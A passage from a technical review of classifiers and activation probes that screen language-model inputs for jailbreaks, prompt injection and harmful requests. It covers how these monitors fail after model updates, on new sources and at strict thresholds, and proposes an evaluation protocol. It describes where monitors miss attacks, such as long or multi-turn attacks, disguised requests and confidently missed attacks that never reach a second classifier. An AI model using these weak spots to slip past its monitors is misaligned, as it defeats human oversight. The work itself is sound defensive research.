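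The windowed design helps with long inputs in particular, but no pooling method is best for all tasks. On public datasets where the training and test texts were similar, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUC of 0.983, slightly above the windowed version's 0.979. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention pooling did worse than a plain average when the probe read a model's answers, with the largest gap on long answers.

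Which vector a probe reads may also matter. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes for harmful chemistry requests did 7% to 12% better when they read the separate outputs of a layer's components instead of the hidden state that accumulates from layer to layer. The typo study and the Gemini probes both use the accumulated state.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that reliable detection requires diverse training data as well as a suitable design. Their clearest evidence is the attention probe, whose miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.9% to 1.3% when they trained it on long prompts. That training cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states for such prompts did not fit in the processors' memory. The evidence for other kinds of diversity is weaker. The training data included 41 attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and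 the windowed probe still missed 26% of such attacks in testing. Kramár and colleagues do not report results for the same probe trained without those 41 examples, so the effect of including them is unknown. None of the classifiers reliably caught deliberately disguised requests.

A probe can also decide alone when its score is very low or very high and pass the remaining prompts to a more expensive classifier, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

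Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they do not report how often the deployed probes miss attacks or raise false alarms in live traffic.

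## Model updates and errors made with high confidence

A model update, unlike a typo, can affect every prompt at once. Suppose a developer trains a probe on one version of a language model and later fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the model. The new version computes a different vector for the same prompt, but the probe still applies the weights w and the constant b that it learned from the old vectors. If the new vectors have the same number of dimensions, the probe still returns a probability for every prompt without an error, so the developer may not notice that the labels have become less accurate. An encoder or a separate guard model avoids this problem because it classifies the text directly, using its own weights.

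### Simulated drift

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated model updates affect a toxicity classifier. They took 10,000 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, half of them toxic, and extracted the last token's vector from two Qwen models. They scaled each vector to length 1 and trained a logistic regression on 7,000 of them to detect toxicity, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. To simulate updates, they then altered the test vectors by increasing amounts, which they call drift, and left the classifier unchanged.

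AUC hardly fell when the drift magnitude σ was below 0.01, but at 0.028 it was 0.4975, no better than chance. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, while average confidence, the probability the classifier gave to the label it chose, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. Their other figures imply about 80%, since the classifier mislabeled 48.3% of all test comments and 38.4% of all test comments were mislabeled with a confidence above 0.8.

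The paper simulated three kinds of drift, rescaling the vectors to length 1 after each, but did not test a real model update. The angles in the table follow from its formulas for 896-dimensional vectors. Its conclusion refers to "realistic model updates", but its appendix warns that real updates may move vectors differently and lists the size of real drift as unknown.

| Kind of drift | Change to the vector z | Rotation at σ = 0.02 | Rotation at σ = 0.15 |
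|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Adds separate random noise to each number, with standard deviation σ | 31° | 77° |
| Directional | Adds σv, where v is the same vector of length 1 for every comment | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Subspace | Mixes z with a randomly rotated copy of itself | 1.8° | 13.5° |

Sahoo and colleagues state that a magnitude of 0.02 corresponds to a rotation of about 1 degree, but for Gaussian drift the angle is about 30 times larger. The noise has 896 components whose squares average 0.02², or 0.0004, so its squared length is about 0.358 and its length is about 0.6. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the original vector z, which has length 1. The angle between the old and new vectors is therefore about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. The stated angle would be right if 0.02 were the length of the whole noise vector.

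They explain the collapse using the same product, 896 × 0.02². They assume a typical score of 1 and noise in the score with a standard deviation of 0.6, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, and they say classification falls to chance at that ratio. But noise of this size would reverse the sign of a score of 1 only about 5% of the time.

A formula that Tsatsos derives helps to estimate the effect on AUC. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the averages are d′ spreads apart, then

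AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.88 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.66. Adding independent noise as large as the spread within each class multiplies the spread by √2, which lowers d′ to 1.17 and AUC to 0.80. To bring AUC down to 0.52, the noise would have to be about 23 times the original spread.

Noise that large is possible because Sahoo and colleagues standardised the vectors, dividing each number by its standard deviation in the training data. If the vectors for different comments were nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.99, each number would typically vary by only 0.0033, and noise of 0.02 would amount to six standard deviations. The noise could have an even larger effect if the classifier relied on combinations of numbers that vary less. Gaussian noise could have caused the collapse if the vectors varied little enough, but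 Sahoo and colleagues do not report how much they varied.

The reported collapse under directional drift is harder to explain. Before rescaling, the score of a shifted vector is

w·(z + σv) + b = (w·z + b) + σ(w·v).

The last term is the same for every comment, so it shifts all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. AUC depends only on that order, so it cannot change. Standardising doesn't affect this argument, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every comment.

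Rescaling the shifted vectors to length 1 can slightly change the order of the comments. At a magnitude of 0.15, the vectors would typically have lengths between 1.006 and 1.016 before rescaling, so rescaling divides them all by nearly the same number. Rescaling could reorder many comments only if the scores were small differences between much larger numbers. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift reduced AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest magnitude.

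A constant shift can ruin accuracy by pushing every comment to the same side of the boundary. If their program calculated AUC from the resulting labels rather than the scores, it would report 0.5. This is only a guess, but anyone could check it in the published code.

The paper also claims that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate. The silhouette score was 0.245 for the base model and 0.198 for the instruction-tuned model. But the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned model has 4 billion, so the difference in scores may be due to model size rather than instruction tuning.

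The risk remains plausible, but the simulation does not measure its size. Gaussian drift is also unrealistic because it moves every comment independently. A real update applies one new set of weights to all prompts, so similar prompts should usually move in similar ways.

### Real fine-tuning and compression

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four tasks at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them unchanged on versions of each model that had undergone real updates. Some updates were quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, update and training sample.

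| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the original weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning often damaged the probes, but the typical loss was far smaller than in the simulation. Of the 231 probes that ended with an AUC below 0.70, 179 were for detecting personal information, a task on which the median AUC was only 0.848 before any update. The 2,520 combinations are also far from independent, because all the fine-tuning results come from eight fine-tuned models, four for each original model, and merging the LoRA weights made almost no difference.

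The next table separates the results by task. Its medians include the quantised models, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger.

| Task of the probe | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 |
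| Unsafe or merely alarming prompts (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 |

As with typos, a small change in AUC can accompany a large loss of recall at a strict threshold. However, the recall figures are imprecise because each test set had at most 300 prompts, about half of them benign. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only one or two benign prompts are wrongly flagged.

The updated models retained most of the information the probes needed. Duan trained new probes on them in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. He also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new vectors back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped vectors. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised AUC above 0.70, which was his criterion for success. For harmful requests,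 AUC after the repair was 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. No such map could undo Gaussian drift, which moves each prompt's vector independently, so real fine-tuning seems to differ from that simulation in the type of change as well as its size.

A second experiment, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found larger losses on XSTest. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary probes then lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100), averaged over six layers. These losses may be larger partly because a few badly affected layers lower an average but not the median, which Duan reports.

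The same researchers had more success with a probe that uses the angles between the prompt's vector and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, rather than the prompt's vector itself. This probe combined several layers and lost only 0.1 to 4.2 points. On the larger model, a version that used one layer at a time was no more robust than an ordinary probe.

Ordinary probes performed worst when the new model was unrelated to the old one. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have vectors of the same length, so the software would accept a probe moved from one to the other, but such probes performed at chance on trivia questions.

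### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos applied his XSTest probes, unchanged, to models that other developers had trained further from the same four base models. Each base model had one instruction-tuned successor and one distilled successor, trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The change in AUC on XSTest ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Given the uncertainty, AUC could have fallen by up to about 0.045 in individual cases.

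In a preliminary run, the average cosine between a prompt's vector in the distilled model and its vector in the base model ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. This corresponds to rotations of about 16 to 38 degrees, which includes the 31 degrees of the simulated Gaussian drift. As in the intervention tests, the size of the movement does not determine the damage, and distillation seems to have largely preserved the order of the scores.

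Distillation changes a model more than a small LoRA update does, so it is surprising that Tsatsos found less damage than Duan. One possible reason is that Tsatsos averaged the vectors over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, while Duan used the vector at the final token after adding the chat format. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that, within the text, authorship probes moved between base and post-trained models lost an average of at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88. The states after the text had changed more from the middle layers onward. Reading both positions in Duan's fine-tuned models would test whether token position explains the difference.

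### Thresholds after an update

An old threshold can stop working after a model update even if the AUC is stable. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's safe but harmful-sounding prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. The AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042 and improved for two of the four models.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a more extreme case for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. The old probe still had an AUC of 0.824 to 0.942, but its accuracy at the old threshold ranged from 0.500 to 0.848. Shifting all the scores by the same amount would produce this pattern, because it would preserve their order but move some prompts across the threshold.

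The researchers then reset the threshold using 100 benign prompts, which raised the lowest accuracy only to 0.595. They had aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% but got 4% to 9% on new prompts. Much of that variation could be due to chance, because the standard error of a 5% rate measured on 100 prompts is about two percentage points.

The loss of AUC after a model update does not reliably indicate how much the false-positive rate has changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.43 between the largest fall in AUC and the largest change in the false-positive rate across ten cases after LoRA fine-tuning of Mistral-7B. That correlation is too weak in so small a sample to establish a link. Shire and Kim trained the same detector several times and found that thresholds can also vary without any update.

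### Expected calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. An evaluator sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence, calculates the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|,

where n_k is the number of predictions in bin k and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 80 prompts with 90% confidence and gets 60 of them right, an accuracy of 75%. It labels another 20 with 60% confidence and gets 12 right, which is exactly 60%. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 points.

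Sahoo and colleagues report in the text that simulated drift raised the calibration error from 1.2% to 22.6%, but a figure caption gives 6.1% and 26.9%. The increase is not surprising, because a logistic regression's label depends on the sign of the score and its confidence depends on the score's absolute size. Noise can reverse the sign without reducing the absolute size, so the classifier can be wrong and still highly confident.

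### Confidence on missed attacks

Detectors can make errors with high confidence even without a model update. Biswas kept three detectors fixed (Protect AI's and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2) and changed the prompts. Each detector used a threshold set for 1% false positives on deepset data. The new prompts included 396 jailbreaks and 210 instructions inserted into BIPIA documents. Of these instructions, 60 added harmful content, such as scams, and 150 tried to change the form of the model's answer, for example by making it reply in another language.

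Biswas's main measure is severity, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with enough misses to calculate it. He concludes that when these detectors miss an attack, they do so "with near-certainty".

The choice of thresholds nearly guarantees this result. A detector misses an attack only if p is below the threshold t, so severity cannot be lower than 1 − t. The thresholds were 0.028 for Protect AI's detector, 0.021 for the smaller Prompt Guard and 0.004 for the larger one, so the minimum severities were 0.972, 0.979 and 0.996.

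Biswas acknowledges this limit and argues that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds. The evidence is reasonable for Protect AI's detector, whose missed attacks had an average p of 0.007 or less. It is weaker for the larger Prompt Guard, whose missed attacks averaged 0.001 to 0.002, because scores spread evenly between zero and the threshold would average 0.002. A threshold of 0.5 would make the test more informative, because severity could then range from 0.5 to 1.

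His comparison of calibration errors does not depend on the threshold. He sorted prompts into bins by p and compared the average p in each bin with the share of its prompts that were attacks. On the documents with harmful insertions, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of 0.062 over all prompts but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The overall error is low mainly because few of the prompts were attacks. Of the 838 documents, 60 were attacks and 778 were benign, so a program that gave every document a probability of zero would have an error of 60/838, or 0.072.

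Biswas proves that if a detector gives m attacks a probability near zero in a test of N prompts, these misses add at most m/N to the overall error. Fifty such misses among 100,000 prompts would add at most 0.0005.

The error on attacks alone has a different weakness. Every attack has a true label of 1, so the measure is one minus the average p, and 0.907 means that the attacks had an average probability of 9.3%. A detector that gave every document a probability of 7.2%, the share of documents that contained attacks, would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an error of 0.928 on the attacks. The measure therefore combines poor calibration with an inability to tell attacks from benign text. A detector with a high error can also still catch most attacks. The larger Prompt Guard caught 78% of these at its very low threshold.

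Some of the missed attacks worked on language models. Biswas gave the 210 altered documents to two Qwen2.5 models with no other defence, and 41% to 43% of the inserted instructions worked. Instructions missed by Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard worked about as often as those they caught.

Confident misses are a problem for systems that send a prompt to a second classifier only when the first is uncertain, such as the combination of probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash that Kramár and colleagues tested. An attack that the first classifier scored very low would never reach the second.

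### Checks with and without labels

Average confidence does not measure how often a classifier is right. If an update reversed the sign of every score, each prompt would receive the opposite label with the same confidence. Accuracy could then fall from 95% to 5% with no change in average confidence.

A less extreme failure can be just as hard to detect from average confidence. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, and an update takes the classifier from 99% confident that they are malicious to 99% confident that they are benign. Recall falls from 100% to zero, but average confidence does not change. A change in average confidence, such as the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 in the simulation, is still a reason to investigate, but it could also mean that users have started to send more difficult prompts.

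The share of prompts that a classifier flags is more useful for detecting a rise in false positives than a loss of recall. When attacks are rare, this share is close to the false-positive rate, so an increase from 1% to 3% would be visible without any labels. But in the earlier example of a classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, losing all recall would reduce the number of flags only from 1,098 to 999, and an ordinary change in traffic could cause the same drop. Running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions shows which classifications have changed, but not which version is right.

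With labelled prompts, a developer can measure recall and the false-positive rate at the current threshold, and use AUC to help find the cause of a failure. Biswas gives examples of the two main causes, a badly set threshold and a model that separates attacks from benign inputs poorly. Qwen2.5-7B, used as a judge, missed 80.5% of the instructions that tried to change the form of the answer, but its AUC was 0.909. The old threshold flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents instead of the intended 1%, so a lower one would catch more attacks while keeping the false-positive rate acceptable. The larger Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.625 on the same task. It missed 96% of the attacks even when its threshold was reset to give 1% false positives on the new benign documents, so it would need retraining or replacement.

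The size of the labelled set limits what such a check can detect. If a probe catches 180 of 200 labelled attacks, its recall is 90% with a margin of error of about four points. A check of that size would detect a collapse like the simulated one but could easily miss a loss of two points.

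## An evaluation that would reveal the gap

The seven steps below test whether an input classifier relies on wording, the source dataset or the last few tokens, and whether a model update has made its labels worse. Checks on the test data come first, because an easy test set makes every later result hard to interpret.

| Step | What to run | What a failure means | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
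| 1. Clean the data and run weak baselines | Remove near-duplicates between training and test data, then score the test set with word counts, a keyword matcher and a source-dataset classifier | A baseline comes close to the classifier, so the test is too easy to show what the classifier learned | The classifier may use shortcuts that the baselines cannot detect |
| 2. Hold out whole datasets | Retrain without each dataset in turn, including benign ones, and test on the missing one | Performance depends on something specific to the training sources | The next source may be unlike all those tested |
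| 3. Test paired edits | Edit prompts to keep or reverse their intent, and have people check the labels | The label follows wording or form, or ignores a change of intent | The classifier may fail on other kinds of edit |
| 4. Fix the threshold in advance | Choose the threshold on validation data, then report recall and the actual false-positive rate for each source | The classifier misses too many attacks at a tolerable false-positive rate, or the threshold does not carry over | Error rates in live traffic may differ |
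| 5. Measure margins and neighbours | Examine correct predictions only | Some correct labels may be fragile, so those prompts need more edits | A classifier with large margins can still rely on a shortcut |
| 6. Report confidence on errors | Show the scores of missed attacks and false alarms | A second classifier that sees only uncertain prompts would not catch these errors | Errors may be rare or common |
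| 7. Repeat after every model update | Run the same labelled prompts through the old and new versions | The update made the classifier worse | Newer attacks and topics may be missing from the test |

### Weak baselines and new sources

Duplicates inflate a score when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data. To find them, an evaluator can compare texts after removing differences in case and spacing, then look for pairs that share most of their short word sequences. Biswas found no near-duplicates across his test sources, but that does not rule out copies in the detectors' training data. If a developer has not published the training data, the evaluator can use prompts that people wrote after the detector's release. All edited versions of a prompt should stay on the same side of the split, as in PIDS-Bench.

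The source-dataset baseline predicts which dataset a prompt came from and uses the share of malicious prompts in that dataset as its score. If this baseline or the word-count baseline performs nearly as well as the classifier, the evaluator needs better test prompts. New sources need the same check because they can have telltale wording of their own.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares a word-count baseline with two encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on prompts from new sources. Akinrele and Gowda trained each model on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset, and repeated the experiment with three random divisions of that pool. The test on these familiar sources had 149 prompts. One test on new sources combined 384 harmful requests from HarmBench with 384 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Another combined 339 injections from a public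 dataset with the 339 harmless NotInject prompts, which contain words typical of attacks. The largest used 3,986 prompts from the Qualifire benchmark, half of them injections. Akinrele and Gowda also tested Protect AI's detector as published. The table shows recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Test | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Protect AI's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 62.5% | 95.7% | 94.5% | 27.4% |
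| HarmBench and Alpaca | 27.8% | 58.3% | 52.2% | 20.6% |
| Injections and NotInject | 54.5% | 34.8% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Qualifire | 15.5% | 30.8% | 29.3% | 33.3% |

No detector was best on every test. Protect AI's detector did best on Qualifire but caught only about one of the 339 attacks in NotInject. Its low recall in the top two rows is less informative because it isn't designed to detect harmful requests. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa's recall was 74.4% on familiar sources and 9.8% on Qualifire, although its AUC on Qualifire was 0.815.

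The word-count classifier beat RoBERTa on the NotInject test, which suggests that the wording there often reveals the label. This may be because the malicious and benign prompts come from different collections, as they do in the HarmBench test. Qualifire supplies both kinds of prompt, so its results are probably a better guide to performance on new sources.

Results also varied widely between training runs. DeBERTa's recall on the NotInject test averaged 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 37 points across the three divisions of the training data. An evaluator who trained it only once could have reached almost any conclusion about how it compares with RoBERTa.

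Akinrele and Gowda attribute the poor recall at low false-positive rates largely to calibration. They suggest temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every prediction by the same constant. However, they calculated recall from the order of the scores, which temperature scaling does not change, so DeBERTa's recall on Qualifire would stay at 9.8%. To improve it, a developer would have to change how the model ranks prompts.

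### Paired edits

To test whether a classifier responds to intent, the evaluator edits individual prompts and compares the labels before and after. Some edits, such as typos, synonyms and layout changes, keep the intent. Others should reverse it with as small a change as possible. For these, the evaluator only needs to turn malicious prompts into harmless ones, which avoids writing new harmful requests.

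Two people should label each edited prompt without seeing the original. If they disagree with each other or with the intended label, the evaluator should exclude the pair of prompts. This check would have made Wang and colleagues' tests with rewritten prompts much easier to interpret.

The share of pairs with both labels right is a more useful measure for the intent-reversing pairs than ordinary accuracy. A classifier that ignores intent gives both prompts in a pair the same label, so it gets exactly one right and its accuracy is 50%. It gets both labels right in 0% of pairs, compared with about 25% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier.

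To test edits that keep a prompt's intent, the evaluator can apply them to prompts that the classifier labelled correctly and count how many labels change. This count means little by itself, since a classifier that flagged everything would never change a label. The edits should come from several writers and sources. In PIDS-Bench, training on one group's harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated errors on similar prompts but left most errors on prompts from other sources.

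### Recall at very low false-positive rates

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for choosing detectors that raise very few false alarms. It contains chatbot conversations, which they treat as free of injections, and inputs from applications that combine an instruction with outside data. They trained their own detectors on 20,000 examples and tested them on about 24,000 from other datasets. The training and test attacks also use different phrases to introduce the injected instruction.

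| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, based on DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% |
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard has a higher AUC than InjecGuard but detects fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The larger of two FLAN-T5 models likewise has a higher AUC than the smaller one (0.985 compared with 0.971) but lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate (55.6% compared with 70.7%).

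If one in 1,000 prompts is an attack, cutting the best detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise its precision from about 9% to 40% but reduce its recall by 29 percentage points.

The evaluation only partly tests new sources. Much of the evaluation set applies the same four attack templates as the training set to different texts, so a high score does not show that the detector would recognise other kinds of attack. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the evaluation data, and write that they should have used validation data.

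A threshold chosen beforehand can produce a very different false-positive rate from the intended one. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, set thresholds on separate data for six monitors that detect harmful responses. The actual rates on the test data ranged from 0.2% to 6.8% for a 1% target, and from 5.6% to 19.0% for a 5% target. These monitors read responses as well as prompts, but an input classifier's false-positive rate can differ from its target in the same way. An evaluator should therefore report both the target and the actual rate.

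The evaluation should also report recall and false positives separately for each source. If a classifier flags 0.05% of all traffic, and all of those flags fall on the 1% of prompts that discuss chemistry, it flags 5% of the chemistry prompts. The overall rate would not reveal this.

### How many benign prompts are enough

Low false-positive rates require large benign test sets. Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent benign prompts. If its true false-positive rate were f, the probability of that result would be

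(1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰.

This probability is 5% when f is about 0.1%, so the test supports the claim that the rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. For other large samples with no false alarms, the limit is about 3/n, where n is the number of prompts.

Prompts from the same source provide less evidence because a classifier tends to treat them alike. If each source contributes m prompts and ρ is the correlation between errors on two prompts from the same source, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

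n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten sources of 300 prompts each and a correlation ρ of 0.01, the 3,000 prompts provide as much information as about 750 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.4%. With a correlation of 0.05, they provide as much as about 190, and the limit is 1.6%. A test with no errors cannot be used to estimate ρ, so the evaluator has to take it from similar tests or report the limit for several plausible values.

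Akinrele and Gowda's test on familiar sources has only 40 benign prompts. One false alarm would be a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so their recall at 1% false positives is the recall with no false alarms. Even no false alarms on 40 independent prompts would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 7.2%. *PromptShield*'s benign set is much larger, but if it makes up half of the 24,000 examples, a rate of 0.05% is only six false alarms.

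### Margins, confident errors and updates

Margins and neighbours are most useful for choosing which prompts to edit next. No one has established how large a margin a prompt classifier needs, so this step should not have a pass mark.

The full distribution of a classifier's confidence scores on its errors is better than an average, and the report should include results at a threshold of 0.5. Biswas gives no average confidence for cases with fewer than ten misses and estimates uncertainty by randomly resampling the attacks 1,000 times. Resampling whole sources or host documents would be more cautious, since attacks that share a source are not independent.

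Running the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version catches 900 of 1,000 attacks. The new one misses 30 of those but catches 10 that the old one missed, so recall falls from 90% to 88%. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of 1,000 attacks, that difference could easily be due to chance. When both are tested on the same attacks, the evaluator can compare the 30 losses with the 10 gains. If the update had no overall effect, the 40 changes would be expected to split evenly, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely.

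Fixed test sets overstate a classifier's resistance to people who adapt their prompts to it, so independent adaptive testing is also necessary.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's evaluation of its newer classifiers relies heavily on adaptive testing and live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tries to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system examines the model's response as well as the prompt, so it covers more than an input classifier does.

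In most comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They also ran the final system on production traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means a system's decisions are recorded without affecting users.

The traffic result is stronger evidence about false alarms than any fixed benign test set. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can be at most slightly higher than the share of queries flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries but defines it as the share of all queries refused, so some of the flags may have been correct. The figure doesn't measure recall, and an average over all traffic can hide a problem with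 particular topics. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

The WildChat thresholds seem to have carried over reasonably well to production traffic. Two earlier systems with a 0.1% target flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of it. WildChat probably resembles Anthropic's traffic more closely than a set of short written instructions such as Dolly does.

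To measure resistance to attack, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people whose attempts were not in the training data. This is held-out testing with new attackers instead of a new dataset. The team chose the weights for combining classifiers using the same test data, which makes the combined result slightly optimistic. Equal weights did almost as well for the best combination, so the effect is probably small.

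Human red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the final system, making about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues counted an approach as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. They found one, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, and describe this as the lowest rate of any system they tested.

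One vulnerability is too few to establish an improvement over the previous version. That version had a rate of 0.00878 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which would produce an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, a system with that rate would have one or none about 48% of the time. The hours and attempts are useful to report, but attempts by the same person are related, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of attempts.

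*Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's account of the first version, reports no statistically significant increase in refusals on live traffic. Anthropic's later article gives the increase as 0.38 percentage points, or 380 more refusals per 100,000 queries. A confidence interval would be more useful to an operator than a significance test because it would show the largest increase consistent with the data.

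Kramár and colleagues' evaluation of Gemini's probes comes closer to the protocol in one respect, because it reports separate results for long inputs and multi-turn conversations, along with adaptive red-teaming. Separate results can reveal failures that an average would hide.

Model cards for openly released detectors usually provide less, though Protect AI's card includes a test on outside datasets and Meta reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate for Prompt Guard 2. HaloGuard 2.0's developers emphasise F1 scores averaged across public benchmarks. Shire and Kim object that the figures on Protect AI's and deepset's cards come from private test sets that outsiders cannot verify and that may change between versions.

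Outside tests can produce very different results from a developer's own. Jacob and colleagues measured a recall of 12.8% for the first Prompt Guard at about 1% false positives, whereas they cite a figure of 71% from Meta's evaluation. Meta's figure may still be correct, because the datasets differ and Jacob and colleagues counted only the detector's "injection" label. But unless the test data are available, a developer's recall figure is little guide to how well a detector will work in another application.

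### The case against testing internals

Measuring a network's internal representations takes time and storage, though the calculations can require little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Saving the vectors for later analysis is more demanding. At two bytes per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, so storing one for each token at all 32 layers of a model would take about 236 gigabytes for a single 900,000-token prompt.

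Many evaluators also lack access to the hidden states. If a protocol required that access, outsiders could not check the classifiers that protect the most widely used closed models.

The most serious objection is that nobody has shown geometric measurements to predict a prompt classifier's performance on new sources, although some predict it for image classifiers. In the two-feature example, the classifier that relied on wording even had the larger margin. A developer with a limited budget might learn more from another thousand well-labelled prompts.

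Guan and colleagues' results also give reason not to assume that internal signals are more reliable than text. They compared four probes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two separate text monitors. The monitors had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.996, while the best probe reached 0.982. At thresholds intended to give 1% false positives, one text monitor and one probe each caught 92.8% of harmful responses, but the monitor's actual false-positive rate was 0.2% and the probe's was 6.8%. The study compared detectors, so it didn't measure the value of examining internals during an evaluation. Internals may still be useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe used different information.

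These objections affect little of the protocol, because most of the steps need only the classifier's scores. Even margins are partly available from outside. If a classifier has a linear last step and returns the probability p that a prompt is malicious, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·h + b.

The absolute value of a prompt's log-odds is its margin multiplied by ‖w‖, which is the same for every prompt. Dividing a low percentile of these values by their median cancels ‖w‖, so an evaluator can compare the relative margins of two classifiers without the hidden vectors, which are needed only for the nearest-neighbour search. If the threshold is not 0.5, the evaluator first subtracts the threshold's log-odds from each prompt's log-odds. The probabilities need enough decimal places, because rounding to three would turn every value above 0.9995 into 1.000.

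Some services return only a label. An outside evaluator can still test them on new sources and paired edits, and measure recall and false positives at the developer's chosen threshold. To measure recall at a 1% false positive rate or confidence on errors, the evaluator would need scores from the developer.
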